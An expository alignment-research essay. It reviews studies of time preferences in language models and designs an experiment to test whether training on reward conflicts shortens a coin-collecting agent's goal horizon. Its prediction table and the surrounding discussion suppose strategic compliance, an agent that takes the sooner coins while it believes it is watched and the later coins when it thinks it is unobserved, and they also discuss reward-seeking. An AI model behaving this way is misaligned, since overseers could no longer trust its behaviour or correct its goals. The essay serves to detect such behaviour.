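Suppose the coin agent's simulation runs at one step per second, so a ten-minute episode has 600 steps, and the agent learns to care only about coins it can get within 600 steps. If a company then gives it work in which each step takes an hour, the same limit covers 25 days. The agent would have a single, general horizon with no exceptions for bankers, but it would still care about outcomes much further in the future than any that training rewarded. Pauses in training and slow replies from users could cause the same mismatch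 between steps and elapsed time.

Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a goal stays within the episode only if the model limits it to some amount of calendar time. A developer could check for the problem by running the simulation at different speeds, so that ten minutes sometimes contains 60 steps and sometimes 6,000. If the agent's willingness to wait depends on the number of steps, its time limit isn't measured in minutes.

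Language models seem to handle clock time poorly. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which models lost track of real-time deadlines even though they could reason about deadlines counted in turns. In their own experiments, they study how a model represents time spans stated in words in a prompt.

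### Where a small model represents the future

Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with four billion parameters. Among other methods, they used activation patching, which means copying part of the model's internal activity from one prompt into its run on another to see whether its choice changes. They found with each of four methods that the model's preferences between sooner and later outcomes depend mainly on its middle and upper layers.

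In those layers, the activity for different time horizons formed ordered clusters, from seconds to centuries. As the model moved from reading the user's message to writing its answer, this graded representation collapsed into a simple preference for the short-term or the long-term option. When the researchers added a long-term direction to the activity in one layer, the relative odds of a long-term answer rose about 3.4-fold. The same region also represented the reliability of a chain of reasoning, so it isn't specific to time.

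The model's choices were much less orderly than its internal activity. In 960 prompts, it chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the six-month option could pay out in time, but the model chose the ten-year option about half the time. It mostly picked whichever option came first. When the researchers swapped the order, it chose the same option in only 6% of cases with a one-year deadline and in none with a two-year deadline. Without a deadline, it chose the ten-year option 96% of the time, and the order hardly mattered.

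Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the same prompts to 29 other models. When the deadline was one to five years, several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, always chose the option that could meet it. But the Claude models seemed to follow a simple rule. They chose the six-month option for every deadline under ten years and almost never chose it when the deadline was exactly ten years. Without a deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 had no clear preference. It chose the ten-year option every time when that option came second, but only 23% of the time when it came first.

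A test of discounting gave contradictory results even within one family of models. On a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between money now and more money later, the Qwen3 models' answers implied a hyperbolic k below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people, so the models looked more patient. The researchers then kept raising the later sum to find when a model would wait. When it reasoned before answering, Qwen3-4B preferred $31 today to $620 in a week, and in one answer it gave inflation as a reason not to wait. That choice implies a k above 2.7 per day, more than 500 times the questionnaire's upper bound of 0.005.

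*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found similarly disordered choices when models could take a smaller sum soon or wait for a larger one of up to about $85. For most models, including several that reason before answering, willingness to wait did not change with the reward's size and delay in the way ordinary discounting predicts.

### Shifting the choice from inside or by instruction

Intervening on a model's internal activity had a more consistent effect than one might expect from these disorderly choices. To find the direction in Qwen3-32B, Mráz and Shenk averaged the model's activity separately over short-term and long-term answers to 400 questions and took the difference. They then asked the model whether a user should take one sum now or another later, with varying amounts and delays from an hour to ten years.

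For each condition, they reported the ratio of later to sooner money at which the model was indifferent between the two. Without any intervention, the later sum had to be 2.67 times the sooner one, averaged over the delays. Adding the direction at full strength in one layer cut this ratio to 1.12, and subtracting it raised the ratio to 8.34. Random directions of the same size had smaller effects that did not consistently match the sign of the intervention.

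The direction may represent more than time. Long-term answers in the training questions also tended to be more abstract and preventive, while short-term ones were more practical and reactive. Mráz and Shenk therefore warn that they may have shifted a broader style of answer.

In their travel-planning test, pushing the model towards the short term made its itineraries pass fewer common-sense checks, while a moderate push towards the long term improved them. This is a further difficulty for developers, because if conflict training acted on the same direction, it might make the coin agent worse at planning within its ten minutes as well as less inclined to pursue later coins. Training on ordinary episodes would then penalise the change.

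Instructions can also shift time preferences, though not reliably. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models in which cases they would give up about 20 cents in one week for a payment in four weeks. They told each model to be future-oriented in one condition and present-oriented in another, then compared the discount factors its answers implied. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to the largest possible difference, 0.33.

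Some models, including GPT-4o, moved in the wrong direction. Others gave the same answer every time or gave nearly random ones. All 12 models are old, and the two that followed the instructions were reasoning models, so current models may do better.

### Why money choices are weak evidence about goals

A model's advice about money is weak evidence of its own goals. Mráz and Shenk ask the model what a user should do. A model whose goals end with the episode could still recommend waiting a year for twice the money, because that is good advice, which graders reward. A model with very long-term goals could tell someone who is behind on the rent to take the cash now.

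Asking about the model's own preferences does not fully solve the problem. Mazyaki and colleagues asked which payment a model would prefer, but a language model in a chat cannot spend the money. Its answer may describe what a typical person or the character in the prompt would choose. The model also gives up nothing by answering, whereas a reward conflict makes an agent give up something it has learned to pursue.

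Another problem with small stakes is that models' attitudes to delay might change as the stakes grow, as some models' attitudes to risk do. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much expected money models would give up to avoid a gamble. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figure rose from about 5% for gambles worth $10 to about 15% for gambles worth $10 million. Two smaller open models stayed close to neutral at every size.

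Some instability in models' preferences may matter less than it seems. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested 12 models on choices between investments with different risks and returns. The models ranked the investments consistently, but moving an option or adding an irrelevant one changed the strength of their preferences. These changes affected the choice only when the model was nearly indifferent. Tests of goal horizons should therefore include some trades where the later payoff is far larger, as well as trades where the model is nearly indifferent.

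### What training on risk suggests about training on time

No published experiment appears to train a model on rare conflicts between rewards during an episode and rewards after it, then test the model on new kinds of conflict. The closest work is on risk, where some researchers want AI systems to be cautious about resources because a misaligned but cautious system might accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating instead of gambling on rebellion. Developers can realistically train this caution only on small gambles, so its value depends on whether it extends to enormous ones.

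In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to make cautious choices when the stakes were low. When the stakes were astronomically high, this training raised the rate of cautious choices from about 2% to about 65% with supervised fine-tuning, and to 46% with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The caution generalised substantially from small stakes to large ones, though the test problems kept the same format.

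Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, also changed the format. They wrote a description of a cautious character and trained four models to behave as if that description were always in their prompt. The training situations were open-ended and included no menus of two options with numerical probabilities. The researchers compared these models with others trained directly on the menus. The test problems removed the menu, hid the decision inside a larger task, required a tool call or replaced the numbers with words such as "likely".

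On these altered problems, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on the menus. When the menu was missing, the menu-trained models often answered in their old template and put the whole budget on the gamble, which looks like a context-specific patch. But on the two Gemma models, menu training did as well as character training or better, so neither method was consistently more general.

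Descriptions such as "I am risk-averse" worked better on all four models than procedures that begin with "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control", which tie the behaviour to a situation. If the same holds for time horizons, a developer might get a more general change by describing an agent that cares only about its current job, though a few training conflicts alone would not provide that description.

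Training for caution also made all four models express a stronger preference for immediate reward, which was the largest consistent side effect. A model's attitude to time can therefore shift even when training doesn't target it. But the test used written questions about preferences, and the shift was measured against the original models, so it may partly reflect the training procedure itself.

Buchanan and Foster showed that fine-tuning can also give an open model a precise attitude to risk within their investment task. A developer could probably train an exact discount rate into a model's answers about money in the same way, but the model might not apply that rate when it decides how to spend its ten minutes.

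### An experiment with a known goal

A direct test would start with an agent whose long-term goal the developer knows. The developer could train a language model to collect coins in a text game, at first rewarding it for the total collected over a very long period. The developer would check that the model reliably gives up coins now to get more later in many settings, including some not used in training. The developer would then switch to ten-minute episodes and reward only the coins collected within each episode.

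Each run would mix 25, 100 or 400 reward conflicts into 100,000 ordinary episodes. The conflicts would be of one, five or 25 kinds, such as trades, loans, seeds to plant and tools to repair. A banker would be present in every conflict and in no ordinary episode, so the model could learn a response tied to the banker even when the conflicts vary. With ten runs for each of the nine combinations, the developer could see how much the outcome varies by chance.

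Every run should train for the same length of time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents for 1.5 billion steps instead of 200 million in the environment where standard training had worked best. When separating situations were very rare, the extra training helped less and less, and the agents still followed the wrong goal more than agents trained for 200 million steps with most of the better methods. If the coin agent almost never takes the sooner coins at first, every run should also begin with the same few worked examples. Otherwise, the number of conflicts will be a poor measure of the training signal.

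The developer would test the agent on kinds of conflict that training did not include, such as the mine, both with and without the banker. Another test would reverse the cue by having the banker offer three coins immediately or ten in five minutes, with both payments inside the episode, so that waiting earns more reward. The developer would also use invented documents, as in the experiments on contrastive beliefs, to vary whether the agent believes anyone is scoring it or training on the result.

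| Test | Context-specific patch | Shorter goal horizon | Reward-seeking | Strategic compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New conflict, banker present, agent expects training | Sooner coins | Sooner coins | Sooner coins | Sooner coins |
| New conflict, no banker, agent expects training | Later coins | Sooner coins | Sooner coins | Sooner coins |
| Banker offers three now or ten within the episode | Three | Ten | Ten | Ten |
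| New conflict, banker present, agent believes it is unobserved | Sooner coins | Sooner coins | Unclear | Later coins |
| New conflict, no banker, agent believes it is unobserved | Later coins | Sooner coins | Unclear | Later coins |

The predictions for a patch assume that the agent has learned to take the sooner coins whenever the banker is present. If the cue is narrower, such as a banker offering a trade, the agent will dig the mine even with the banker standing beside it. It is also hard to predict what a reward-seeking agent will do when nobody is scoring, so to distinguish reward-seeking from a shorter goal horizon, the developer would also need documents that change which choice the grader prefers.

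The effects of adding more conflicts, or more varied ones, should also differ between these cases. If the agent is learning a patch, more conflicts of one kind will improve its choices with the banker and barely change them elsewhere. If its horizon is getting shorter, more varied training conflicts should increasingly change its choices in unfamiliar conflicts too. Reward-seeking should spread in the same way, but the agent's behavior should depend more and more on what it believes about the grader. A strategic agent that already passes every conflict should hardly change as conflicts are added, because it no longer loses any reward.

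Most agents will probably learn a mixture of a context-specific patch and a general change, and the developer can measure the share of each on the log-odds scale of the two-parameter illustration. Suppose conflict training raises the chance of taking the sooner coins from 12% to 88% with the banker present, a rise of 4 in log-odds. If the chance without the banker goes from 12% to 27%, a rise of 1, about a quarter of the change is general.

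### Controls for the experiment

One control group should receive the same amount of ordinary training without any conflicts. A second should meet bankers whose offers all fall within the episode, to test whether meeting bankers is enough to change the agent. A third should face conflicts that reward taking the later coins. If that group also shifts towards the sooner coins, something other than what the conflicts reward is causing the shift. Dhoot and colleagues used similar controls, training some models on a character who seeks risk and others on the keeper of a small-town mineral collection who has no stated attitude to risk.

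The developer also has to rule out confusion and lost ability. An agent that doesn't dig may have forgotten how, so the developer should tell each agent to dig and check that it can. The developer should also check that each agent can say which coins will arrive before the episode ends, since many models in the deadline tests could not use that information. Option order and the system prompt could also make the results misleading, so the developer should swap the order of the options and test every conflict under both the old and new system prompts.

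If an agent passes the unfamiliar conflicts, researchers can use larger prizes and longer delays to test what kind of horizon it has. They can also offer it three coins now or four in five minutes. An agent with a steep discount may take the three, while one that counts every coin equally until the episode ends will wait. If an agent fails the unfamiliar conflicts, magnifying the parameter change from conflict training could reveal a partial general change.

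The old goal could remain alongside the new behaviour. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents trained on one goal and then another still partly valued features of the first. Agents trained on diamond shapes and then on stars valued the star shape much less than agents trained on stars alone, and put more weight on the colour red instead. The developer should repeat the tests after further ordinary training, because a suppressed interest in later coins might return.

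A planted goal may still be easier or harder to change than one that develops on its own. The developer could vary how the goal is planted, for example by comparing agents rewarded for choosing later coins in thousands of situations with agents given only descriptions of a character that makes those choices. If both kinds of agent respond to conflicts in the same way, the result is more likely to apply to goals that nobody planted.
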